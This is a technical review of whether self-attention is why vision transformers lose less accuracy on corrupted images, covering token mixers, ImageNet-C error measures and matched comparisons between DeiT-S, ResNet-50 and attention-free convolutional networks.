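# Self-attention, convolution, pooling and MLP token mixers under image corruptions

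## Token mixers and how corruption error is measured

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small patches, turning each patch into a vector of numbers, and passing information between those vectors with an operation called self-attention. Convolutional networks, the older design, pass information with small sliding filters. The two designs reach similar accuracy on clean photographs, but vision transformers often lose less accuracy when the photographs are corrupted by noise, blur or weather effects. Many researchers have credited self-attention for this difference.

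That credit is hard to check, because a transformer and a typical convolutional network differ in much more than this one operation. Checking it requires a description of the network that isolates the operation and a measure of corruption damage that stays the same from paper to paper. A good description has existed since 2021, but researchers have published two different quantities for corruption damage under one name, and at least one widely read table mixes them.

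### From an image to tokens

A standard vision transformer (ViT) takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and cuts it into non-overlapping squares of 16 × 16, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns them into a feature vector, called a token. In DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters that recurs throughout this literature, a token has 384 entries, or channels. Stacking the tokens gives a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows (tokens) and $C$ columns (channels):

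$$X = \text{InputEmb}(I), \qquad X \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times C}.$$

The tokens then pass through a stack of near-identical blocks. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, gave the general form of this block a name, MetaFormer, and wrote it as two steps:

$$Y = \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}(X)) + X,$$

$$Z = \sigma(\text{Norm}(Y)\,W_1)\,W_2 + Y.$$

Norm rescales the features to a standard range. The token mixer passes information between positions. In the second step, the channel MLP multiplies each token by a learned matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix $W_2$. It processes each token separately, so no information moves between positions. The "$+X$" and "$+Y$" are skip connections, which add a step's input back to its output.

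MetaFormer does not specify the token mixer. Using self-attention gives a transformer, and using a matrix that acts across positions gives an MLP-like network. Within a block, nearly all information that passes between positions goes through the mixer, though normalization can also pass a little. Yu and colleagues (2021), for example, computed the normalization mean and variance over all tokens together in PoolFormer, their network with pooling as the mixer, so each token's scale depends weakly on the whole image.

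Many later networks change the grid size across four stages instead of keeping it constant. PoolFormer starts with 56 × 56 tokens for a 224-pixel image and shrinks the grid to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and then 7 × 7. The layers that shrink the grid are convolutions, which also mix neighbouring positions.

### Six mixers on four tokens

The example input is four tokens in a row with one channel each, $x = (1, 1, 3, 1)$, where the 3 might be a spike of noise. The example omits normalization. In its simplest form, each mixer below computes a weighted sum, $u_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$, and the mixers differ in where the weights $A_{ij}$ come from. The last column gives the output at the second token.

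| Mixer | Weight $A_{ij}$ | Reach | Weights | $u_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | softmax over $j$ of $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ | global | image-dependent | 2.42 |
| Depthwise convolution | learned kernel value for the offset $j - i$ | local | static | −2 |
| Average pooling | $1/K$ inside the window, with 1 subtracted at $j = i$ | local | static | 0.67 |
| Spatial MLP | learned entry $W_{ij}$ | global | static | −1.5 |
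| Random mixing | random entry $R_{ij}$, frozen | global | static | 1.42 |
| Identity | 1 if $j = i$, otherwise 0 | none | static | 1 |

**Self-attention** first computes three versions of each token, called query, key and value, with learned matrices: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$, $V = XW_V$. The output is

$$\text{SA}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\,W_L,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query and $W_L$ is one more learned matrix. The softmax exponentiates each row of scores and divides by the row's sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. In the example, set all the learned matrices to 1. The scores for the second token are (1, 1, 3, 1), the weights come to about (0.10, 0.10, 0.71, 0.10), and the output is 2.42. Now remove the spike, so that $x = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. The weight on the third token drops from 0.71 to 0.25, though no parameter has changed. This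 is what "image-dependent" means, and none of the other five mixers has the property. It can cut either way under noise, since here the attention went straight to the spike.

Real transformers run several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each on a slice of the channels. Window attention, as in the Swin transformer, sums only over a small region, so the mixer is local but its weights still depend on the image. With windows {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the spike would not affect the second token's output, which would be 1.

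**Depthwise convolution** slides one small learned kernel per channel across the grid. With the kernel (−1, 2, −1), the second token gets −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. Kernel values can be negative, so a convolution can subtract a token's neighbours and respond to edges, where the softmax weights alone can only average. In practice the mixer comes with extra parts. Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, used

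$$\text{Conv}_{\text{pw2}}(\text{Conv}_{\text{dw}}(\sigma(\text{Conv}_{\text{pw1}}(X)))),$$

in which the two pointwise convolutions (pw) act on each token alone and only the 7 × 7 depthwise one (dw) moves information between positions. This "token mixer" therefore contains channel processing and a nonlinearity of its own.

**Average pooling** has no learned parameters. On a real image the window is a square of $K \times K$ tokens, 3 × 3 in PoolFormer; in the row of four it covers three tokens. The output at the second token is (1 + 1 + 3)/3 − 1 = 0.67. The subtraction looks odd until one remembers the skip connection, which adds the token back and leaves the plain average, 1.67. (With normalization switched on, the two no longer cancel exactly.)

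**A spatial MLP** learns a separate weight for every pair of positions. If the row of weights for the second token is (0.5, 0, −1, 1), the output is 0.5 + 0 − 3 + 1 = −1.5. MLP-like networks often use two such matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Each output can draw on the whole image, as in self-attention, but the weights are the same for every image. This makes the spatial MLP a useful control for separating the effect of access to the whole image from the effect of weights that depend on the image.

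**Random mixing** also multiplies by a full matrix across positions, but the matrix is not trained. The code in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* draws uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, applies a softmax to each row, and freezes the result. For the draw (0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9), the weights are about (0.16, 0.28, 0.21, 0.35) and the output is 1.42. No weight in a row can exceed another by more than a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, so with 196 tokens every weight lies between roughly 0.003 and 0.008, and the mixer is fairly close to a plain average over the whole image.

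**The identity** returns each token unchanged. Yu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that it does no mixing and use it as a minimum baseline. A network built on it still combines information across positions in the downsampling convolutions and in the final average over all tokens.

The computation needed for self-attention, spatial MLPs and random mixing grows with the square of the number of tokens, while for pooling and convolution it grows in proportion to that number. Four-stage networks therefore tend to save global mixers for the last two stages, where few tokens remain. State-space mixers, which scan the tokens in sequence and carry a running state, are another way to mix information across the whole image with less computation.

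### ImageNet-C

The standard test of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 algorithmic corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
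- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, but they may use ordinary augmentation and other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four spare corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers can tune without using the test corruptions. Some researchers have averaged the spares into their results.

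Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, meaning the share of images for which its top guess is wrong. The simplest summary is the raw corruption error, the plain average over all 75 conditions:

$$\text{raw error} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to adjust for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. They divided the error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and averaged the 15 ratios:

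$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{normalized mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_c \text{CE}_c.$$

AlexNet's normalized mean corruption error (mCE) is 100 by construction, and lower is better. The choice of baseline is arbitrary. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives the normalized and unnormalized formulas side by side and uses the name mCE only for the normalized one. Wider use of this convention would have prevented a good deal of confusion.

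A third measure, retention, is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses it as its main metric. In that paper, DeiT-S classifies 79.9% of clean images and 58.1% of corrupted ones correctly, so its retention is 58.1/79.9 = 72.7%. The paper's retention figures are worth recalculating, because at least one doesn't match the accuracies listed with it. For one ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the table lists a retention of 46%, but the accuracies of 43.9% on corrupted images and 79.0% on clean ones give 56%.

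A worked example of the other two measures can use DeiT-S's accuracy on three corruptions from Zhou and colleagues, and AlexNet's errors from *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*, part of the source code of an OpenMMLab evaluation toolkit.

| Corruption | DeiT-S accuracy | DeiT-S error | AlexNet error | CE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise | 54.7 | 45.3 | 89.4 | 50.6 |
| Frosted glass blur | 38.1 | 61.9 | 82.6 | 74.9 |
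| Brightness | 73.6 | 26.4 | 56.5 | 46.8 |
| Mean | 55.5 | 44.5 | 76.2 | 57.4 |

The same predictions give 44.5 on one scale and 57.4 on the other. Extending the sum to ten corruptions (all the noise and weather types, plus defocus, glass and motion blur) gives 44.3 and 53.9.

Normalization also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so an extra point of error on brightness adds about 1.6 times as much to the normalized score as one on impulse noise. Two networks with different strengths can therefore rank in one order by raw error and the opposite order by normalized error.

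### Two quantities called mCE

Zhou and colleagues report an mCE of 56.2 for a small ViT trained with the DeiT recipe. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports 42.8 for DeiT-S. Both networks were trained for 300 epochs and have a clean accuracy of 79.9%, so the 13-point gap probably means that the two mCE figures don't measure the same thing.

A mean accuracy of 58.1% on corrupted images means a raw error of 41.9%, which is close to Bai and colleagues' figure and far from 56. The remaining 0.9-point difference probably comes from the choice of corruptions. The detailed table in Zhou and colleagues covers 16 corruptions, including three of the extra corruptions (Gaussian blur, speckle noise and saturation), but omits zoom blur and elastic distortion. Without those three extras, the average error on the 13 remaining standard corruptions is 42.8%.

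ResNet-50 provides an independent check that the numbers Bai and colleagues call mCE are raw errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a normalized mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with 23.9% clean error, while Bai and colleagues list 57.9 for one with 23.1% clean error and a conventional training recipe. The 0.8-point difference in clean error cannot plausibly explain a gap of about 19 points between the reported mCE values.

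The difference in scale matters most when someone copies a number from one scale into a table that uses the other, as appears to have happened in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*. Its robustness table lists a "Robust-ResNet", a purely convolutional network, at an mCE of 34.9. No other network in the table trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000-class set gets below 41.7. If the 34.9 were on the same scale as the other entries, it would settle much of the argument about attention's role in robustness.

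The figure comes from *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). The largest version of one Robust-ResNet design in that paper has the same number of operations (17.3 billion), clean accuracy (81.6%), ImageNet-C score (34.9) and scores on two other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report 42.8 for DeiT-S, so their ImageNet-C scores are on the raw scale. They also tested two networks that Yu and colleagues (2022) list: Swin-T, a small Swin transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers.

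| Network | Raw error | Normalized mCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S, or ViT-S with its recipe | 42.8 (Bai and colleagues) | 56.2 (Zhou and colleagues) |
| ConvNeXt-T | 41.6 (Wang and colleagues) | 53.2 (Yu and colleagues (2022)) |
| Swin-T | 48.4 (Wang and colleagues) | 62.0 (Yu and colleagues (2022)) |
| Robust-ResNet, largest size | 34.9 (Wang and colleagues) | about 45 (converted) |

For both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, the normalized error is 1.28 times the raw error. Applying that factor to Robust-ResNet's 34.9 gives about 45. The conversion is rough, since the true ratio depends on which corruptions cause a network the most errors, but it is good enough to show that 34.9 is a raw error in a column of normalized ones. At 45, Robust-ResNet would fall between ConvNeXt-B (46.8) and the best networks in the table with similar compute (42.6), which is a strong result for a network without attention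 but not the large lead it appears to have at 34.9.

Even on a single scale, small differences between papers are not very reliable, and comparisons within one table are much safer. Swin-T has a normalized mCE of 62.0 in Yu and colleagues' table and 59.6 in Zhou and colleagues'. ConvNeXt-T has 53.2 in Yu and colleagues' table, but 54.8 in one of Zhou and colleagues' tables and 53.2 in another. ConvNeXt-T leads Swin-T by 4.8 to 8.8 points, depending on which figures are compared. Some of this variation may come from image processing, since *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that research groups have run ImageNet-C through slightly different pipelines.

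### What a controlled swap can show

Even when corruption errors are on the same scale, a difference between two networks may not come from their token mixers. Bai and colleagues objected in 2021 that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a ViT with about 86 million, and had trained the two on different data, for different lengths of time, and with different augmentation. Any of these differences could change corruption error even if attention had no effect.

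Matching two models in size and training leaves architecture as the explanation for a difference in their errors. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a transformer block combines several design choices, and the network has other layers around it. ResNet-50 begins with an overlapping 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling layer that together shrink the image fourfold, while DeiT-S cuts the image into 16-pixel patches in one step. ResNet-50 also puts a normalization and an activation after every convolution, whereas a transformer block has fewer of both. If DeiT-S makes fewer errors than a well-matched ResNet-50, the experiment shows only that something in its architecture helps.

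Write corruption error as a function $E(m, b, t)$ of the mixer $m$, the rest of the network $b$ and the training $t$. A comparison of whole networks measures

$$E(\text{conv}, b_1, t_1) - E(\text{attention}, b_2, t_2),$$

in which three things change at once. A controlled swap measures

$$E(\text{conv}, b, t) - E(\text{attention}, b, t),$$

and whatever difference remains belongs to the mixer, at least for that backbone and that training.

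The MetaFormer block makes it easy to swap one token mixer for another. ConvFormer, from Yu and colleagues (2022), uses convolution in all four stages. CAFormer uses self-attention in the last two stages instead, with the same number of blocks and channels. Their smallest versions have 27 and 26 million parameters, respectively. The comparison is still not perfectly controlled, because the two models differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues trained CAFormer with a different optimizer because it lost some accuracy with the usual one at a large batch size, and replacing the convolutional mixer also removes the extra nonlinearity inside it.

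Even in a well-controlled comparison, the effect of a mixer may depend on the rest of the network. If the first layer already removes most of the damage from noise, attention has less left to repair, and replacing another mixer with attention in a different backbone could show a larger gain. Agreement across several backbones is therefore stronger evidence than one carefully controlled pair.

### Why clean accuracy belongs next to corruption error

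A network that is better at recognizing objects in general will usually do better on corrupted images too. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this in the first results on their benchmark. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and normalized mCE from 100 to 76.7, which looks like a large gain in robustness. They then computed a relative mCE, which replaces each error by its *increase* over the clean error:

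$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer errors on corrupted images because it was more accurate overall, but corruption raised its error rate by about as much as it raised AlexNet's. Bai and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their own 300-epoch results. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 1.8 points on clean images, so they called the comparison on corrupted images unfair and added the larger ResNet-101, whose clean accuracy is within 0.3 points of DeiT-S's.

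Retention and relative mCE, by contrast, can make a poor classifier look robust, so neither kind of measure is enough alone. A network with 50% clean accuracy and 45% corrupted accuracy retains 90% of its accuracy but is still wrong more often than DeiT-S under corruption.

Clean accuracy does not determine corruption error. In the 2019 results, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, a related convolutional network, raised clean accuracy by one point and cut normalized mCE by 8.5 points. Corruption error can even fall when clean accuracy falls. When Wang and colleagues gave one of their convolutional networks a first layer that cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, its clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.9%, while its raw corruption error fell from 47.7% to 42.5%, slightly below that of DeiT-S.

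## DeiT-S against ResNet-50 with matched training

Self-attention's reputation for corruption robustness dates largely from 2021, when several groups compared early vision transformers with established convolutional networks. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) reported a normalized mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 and 45.5 for the vision transformer ViT-L/16, and argued that attention is crucial to the improvement. But ViT-L/16 has 305 million parameters, compared with ResNet-50's 26 million, and was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of labelled photographs than the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. The 31-point gap therefore combines the effects of size, data and architecture.

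Paul and Chen's other comparison was more closely matched. BiT is a family of enlarged ResNets, and the version they tested had 388 million parameters. It was pretrained on the same dataset as ViT-L/16 and had nearly the same clean accuracy (84.7% against 85.2%). Its normalized mCE was 58.3, a gap of 12.8 points from ViT-L/16. The two networks still differed in optimizer and regularization.

To test attention more directly, Paul and Chen compared ResNet-50 with smaller networks that contain some form of attention, using three benchmarks other than ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, a ViT-S trained only on standard ImageNet classified 26.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 25.3%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k had a much larger effect, raising a ViT-B's accuracy from 28.2% to 41.8%. Paul and Chen acknowledged that the training of their attention networks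 differed, particularly in regularization.

Other results from that year conflicted on whether transformers need the extra data. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), ViTs were at least as robust as ResNets after enough pretraining, but less robust than ResNets of similar size when both were trained only on standard ImageNet. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), DeiT-S, trained without extra data, had a lower corruption error than a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, an augmentation method designed for corruption robustness. DeiT's training recipe, which relies on heavy augmentation, probably explains the conflict. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* also found that both kinds of network were more vulnerable when trained without augmentation.

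### Equal clean accuracy after 100 epochs

Bai and colleagues tried to remove differences in size, data and training. They chose DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are close in size, and trained both on standard ImageNet for 100 epochs.

At first, each network kept roughly its usual training recipe. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that dropped tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularization except weight decay. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, and three augmentations: RandAug, which applies random image operations; Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Bai and colleagues removed random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation from the DeiT recipe to avoid over-regularizing such a short run.

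DeiT-S and ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, 76.8% and 76.9% respectively. On ImageNet-C, the raw corruption error was 48.0% for DeiT-S and 57.9% for ResNet-50. Clean accuracy can't explain this gap, but the training recipe still could, so Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with one part of DeiT-S's recipe after another.

| ResNet-50 recipe | Clean accuracy | Raw corruption error | Gap to DeiT-S |
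| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, step schedule, no augmentation | 76.9 | 57.9 | 9.9 |
| SGD, cosine schedule | 77.4 | 56.9 | 8.9 |
| AdamW, cosine schedule | 76.4 | 59.3 | 11.3 |
| AdamW, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.3 | 55.6 | 7.6 |
| SGD, cosine, RandAug and CutMix | 76.7 | 56.3 | 8.3 |
| SGD, cosine, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1 | 55.1 | 7.1 |
| SGD, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4 | 54.0 | 6.0 |
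| SGD, cosine, RandAug and Mixup | 75.7 | 52.3 | 4.3 |

ResNet-50 did not do best with DeiT-S's full recipe. AdamW made it worse, and so did adding CutMix to RandAug and Mixup. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) reports a similar interaction between recipe and architecture. A loss that rewards consistent predictions on differently augmented copies of an image often raised ViT-S's corruption accuracy by close to five points, but gave mixed results for ResNet-50. Using the same recipe for both models can therefore favor one of them, so Bai and colleagues were right to look for the recipe that suits ResNet-50.

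They concluded that training differences are not the main cause of the gap, since DeiT-S stayed ahead of even the best ResNet-50. This understates the effect of training on corruption robustness, where the better recipe removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points, more than half the gap. The conclusion fits ImageNet-A better, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, where the recipe closed about a third of the gap.

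The remaining 4.3 points are also somewhat uncertain. Bai and colleagues picked the best recipe by its scores on the test benchmarks, which favours ResNet-50. But they listed results for only five of the eight combinations of the three augmentations, and the chosen ResNet-50 is 1.1 points less accurate than DeiT-S on clean images.

### Distillation, longer training and a hybrid

Bai and colleagues next tested whether ResNet-50 could learn robustness from DeiT-S through distillation, in which a student network trains to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. With DeiT-S as its teacher, ResNet-50 had a raw corruption error of 54.2%, slightly better than the 55.6% of a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe and no teacher, but still 6.2 points worse than DeiT-S. In the opposite direction, DeiT-S trained with the teacherless ResNet-50 as its teacher had an error of 49.3%, only 1.3 points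 worse than DeiT-S alone and 6.3 points better than the ResNet-50. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 76.8% throughout.

Each student therefore ended up near the usual error of its own architecture. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that robustness "arguably" comes from the transformer's design. The result is decent evidence that architecture in general matters, but the student copies the teacher on training images, so distillation doesn't directly push it to copy the teacher's behaviour on ImageNet-C's corruptions. The result is also not evidence for attention in particular, because every other difference between the two architectures remains after distillation.

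A hundred epochs of training is normal for ResNets but short for transformers, so Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe for both networks. Raw corruption error fell by about as much for ResNet-50 (from 55.6% to 50.3%) as for DeiT-S (from 48.0% to 42.8%). They did not report a 300-epoch run with SGD, RandAug and Mixup, the combination that had worked best for ResNet-50, so the remaining 7.5-point gap is probably larger than it would be with a well-trained ResNet-50.

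The larger ResNets in the same experiment provide a better match on clean accuracy.

| Pair, 300 epochs | Clean accuracy | Raw corruption error | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 and DeiT-S | 78.1 and 79.9 | 50.3 and 42.8 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-101 and DeiT-S | 80.2 and 79.9 | 45.8 and 42.8 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-200 and DeiT-B | 82.1 and 81.8 | 40.8 and 38.0 | 2.8 |

ResNet-101 needs about twice as many parameters as DeiT-S to come this close. A three-point gap is also too large to attribute to chance in training. When Wang and colleagues later trained networks of similar size three times each with different random seeds, the standard deviation of their raw corruption error was between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

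Bai and colleagues came closest to testing attention with a hybrid network. They fed the output of the fourth block of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, into DeiT-Mini, a small transformer with about 10 million parameters. The hybrid has about 21 million parameters, close to both DeiT-S and ResNet-50, and they trained all three networks with the DeiT recipe. They described the hybrid as more robust than ResNet-50 but less robust than DeiT-S, and concluded that "self-attention-like architectures" are essential for performance on unusual images.

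They state gains of 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have lost their natural textures. They state no gain on ImageNet-C. The hybrid is therefore weak evidence for any claim about noise, blur or weather, although later papers have cited it for robustness in general. The hybrid also contains whole transformer blocks, with their normalization, activation and channel MLPs, so even a clear gain on ImageNet-C would not have shown that attention was the cause.

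### The same comparison with a stronger ResNet-50

Zhou and colleagues made a second matched comparison in 2022, using the normalized scale. They changed ResNet-50 in three steps and trained the new versions for 300 epochs with the recipe they used for ViT-S.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Normalized mCE | Change in mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 76.7 | |
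| + DeiT recipe | 79.0 | 43.9 | 69.7 | −7.0 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8 | 50.1 | 63.1 | −6.6 |
| + strided convolution | 80.2 | 52.1 | 61.6 | −1.5 |
| ViT-S, DeiT recipe | 79.9 | 58.0 | 56.2 | |

The three changes together remove 15.1 points of the original 20.5-point gap, about three quarters. ViT-S also needed the modern recipe. An earlier version with 8 blocks instead of 12 and without that recipe had a normalized mCE of 63.5, worse than the final ResNet-50.

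The improvement from each step is less certain than the total improvement. The table lists a corrupted accuracy of 43.9% for the recipe-only ResNet-50, but elsewhere in the paper Zhou and colleagues report 50.6% for a ResNet-50 with the same 79% clean accuracy. The other two groups' results are closer to the higher figure. Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch run has a raw error of 50.3%, or an accuracy of 49.7%, and Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 48.8%. If the true value is around 50%, the recipe accounts for most of the improvement and squeeze-and-excitation for almost none.

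This matters because squeeze-and-excitation is itself a simple kind of attention. It averages the features over all positions, passes the average through two small learned layers, and uses the result to rescale the channels:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad s = \text{sigmoid}\big(W_b\,\text{ReLU}(W_a \bar{x})\big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i \odot s.$$

The scaling $s$ depends on the whole image but is the same at every position, so the operation can strengthen or weaken a channel but cannot choose which tokens to draw on. The 6.6-point step is only weak evidence that image-dependent weights help even without self-attention, because the numbers conflict. Since the final ResNet-50 includes this image-dependent scaling, the 5.4 points by which ViT-S beats it do not measure the difference between attention and no attention.

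Zhou and colleagues concluded from this comparison that the advantage "may come from" the architecture of ViTs with self-attention, but by the end of the paper they describe self-attention as a verified contributor. One reason to doubt this is that ConvNeXt-T, which has no self-attention, classifies 59.1% of corrupted images correctly in their own tables, slightly more than DeiT-S at 58.1%. They still rated DeiT-S as more robust because it has fewer parameters and higher retention, but the difference in retention is only 0.7 points, which is weak evidence for crediting self-attention.

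### From architecture to attention

Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that DeiT-S has some architectural advantage over ResNet-50. They don't show that attention is the cause, because the two networks differ in nearly every part.

| Part | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layers | overlapping 7 × 7 convolution, then pooling | separate 16 × 16 patches |
| Grid of positions | 56 × 56, shrinking to 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 throughout |
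| Mixing between positions | 3 × 3 convolution | self-attention |
| Normalization | batch normalization after every convolution | layer normalization, twice per block |
| Activation | ReLU, three per block | GELU, one per block |

Several of these differences could affect performance on corrupted images. For instance, batch normalization rescales features with averages stored from the training images, which may not fit a noisy or foggy image. Layer normalization instead computes its averages from each image.

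In the notation used earlier for controlled swaps, with $b_R$ and $b_D$ for the backbones of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S and $t$ for their shared training, the measured gap splits into two terms:

$$E(\text{conv}, b_R, t) - E(\text{attn}, b_D, t) = \underbrace{E(\text{conv}, b_R, t) - E(\text{conv}, b_D, t)}_{\text{backbone}} + \underbrace{E(\text{conv}, b_D, t) - E(\text{attn}, b_D, t)}_{\text{mixer}}.$$

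Both terms contain $E(\text{conv}, b_D, t)$, the error of a network with DeiT-S's backbone and convolution as its mixer. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained such a network. A three-point gap could therefore come entirely from the mixer, entirely from the backbone, or from a backbone that lowers error by five points combined with attention that raises it by two.

Bai and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to fool the network. After training against such attacks, ResNet-50 classified 32.3% of attacked images correctly and DeiT-S 40.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation with DeiT-S's GELU raised its accuracy to 40.3% too. Without this test, the eight-point gap would have looked like another advantage of transformers. Bai and colleagues did not try a comparable replacement in their corruption experiments.

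### Robust networks without attention

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, supplied the missing replacements and reached the opposite conclusion. They started with four convolutional designs that used 3 × 3 depthwise kernels and about as much computation as DeiT-S, and trained them all with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe. The initial designs had a raw corruption error of 47.7% to 50.1%, against 42.8% for DeiT-S. Cutting the image into 16-pixel patches lowered the error by 4.0 to 5.8 points, more than any other single change. Also enlarging the kernels and keeping only one normalization and one activation layer per block brought the error to between 40.9% and 42.3%, slightly better than DeiT-S in all four cases, with similar clean accuracy (79.0% to 79.9%, against 79.8%). Larger kernels give convolution a reach closer to that of attention, but they were not essential.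 With patches, fewer normalization and activation layers, and the original 3 × 3 kernels, the error was 40.7% to 43.0%. The networks remained well behind DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, with 11.8% to 14.0% accuracy against 19.9%.

Changes to the backbone alone can close the whole gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, so a network does not need self-attention to match DeiT-S under corruption. Attention may still help within DeiT-S, since two networks can reach the same error for different reasons. Wang and colleagues also chose their designs after seeing scores on these benchmarks, whereas DeiT-S had no such tuning, so a lead of one or two points over it means little. Their result makes the effect of the token mixer uncertain, and measuring that effect requires swapping mixers within one backbone, as in the comparison between ConvFormer and CAFormer.

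Pinto, Torr and Dokania raised a broader objection in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) and, at greater length, in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022). They cautioned against crediting self-attention whenever a transformer beats a convolutional network. They also criticized Bai and colleagues for making the two networks comparable by cutting down DeiT's training recipe, which weakens DeiT. That criticism is fair for the 100-epoch runs, but the 300-epoch runs used the full recipe and DeiT-S still came out ahead.

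Pinto and colleagues preferred to compare each network at its best, using published versions with ImageNet-21k pretraining. ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B, a transformer of the same size, by 2.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-R and 3.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. Among the larger versions, Swin-L was 1.3 points ahead of ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-A and slightly behind on the other two. Their main results do not include ImageNet-C, so they are only indirect evidence about corruption. This kind of comparison can also be sensitive to how the input images are prepared. When Pinto and colleagues changed the preparation for one BiT network, its clean accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.1% and its ImageNet-A accuracy from 11.0% to 26.9%, which is more than most of the differences between architectures.

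Their more direct test examined the common argument that attention helps a network learn more robust features by letting it compare all parts of an image. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to determine the label, and fine-tuned convolutional networks and transformers on the pairs. Randomizing the photograph barely changed accuracy, which stayed above 95% for every network, but randomizing the digit reduced it to about 50%, the level of guessing. The transformers relied on the digit, the easier half, just as the convolutional networks did, even though they could attend to both halves.

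Work from 2025 and 2026 has done little to separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the network. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares ResNet and ViT versions of CLIP, OpenAI's family of models trained on images with captions. All had the same training data, and the ViTs did much better under corruption, but they were also much more accurate on clean images. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that research on ViTs and common corruptions has measured the loss of performance but not looked for its cause inside the network.

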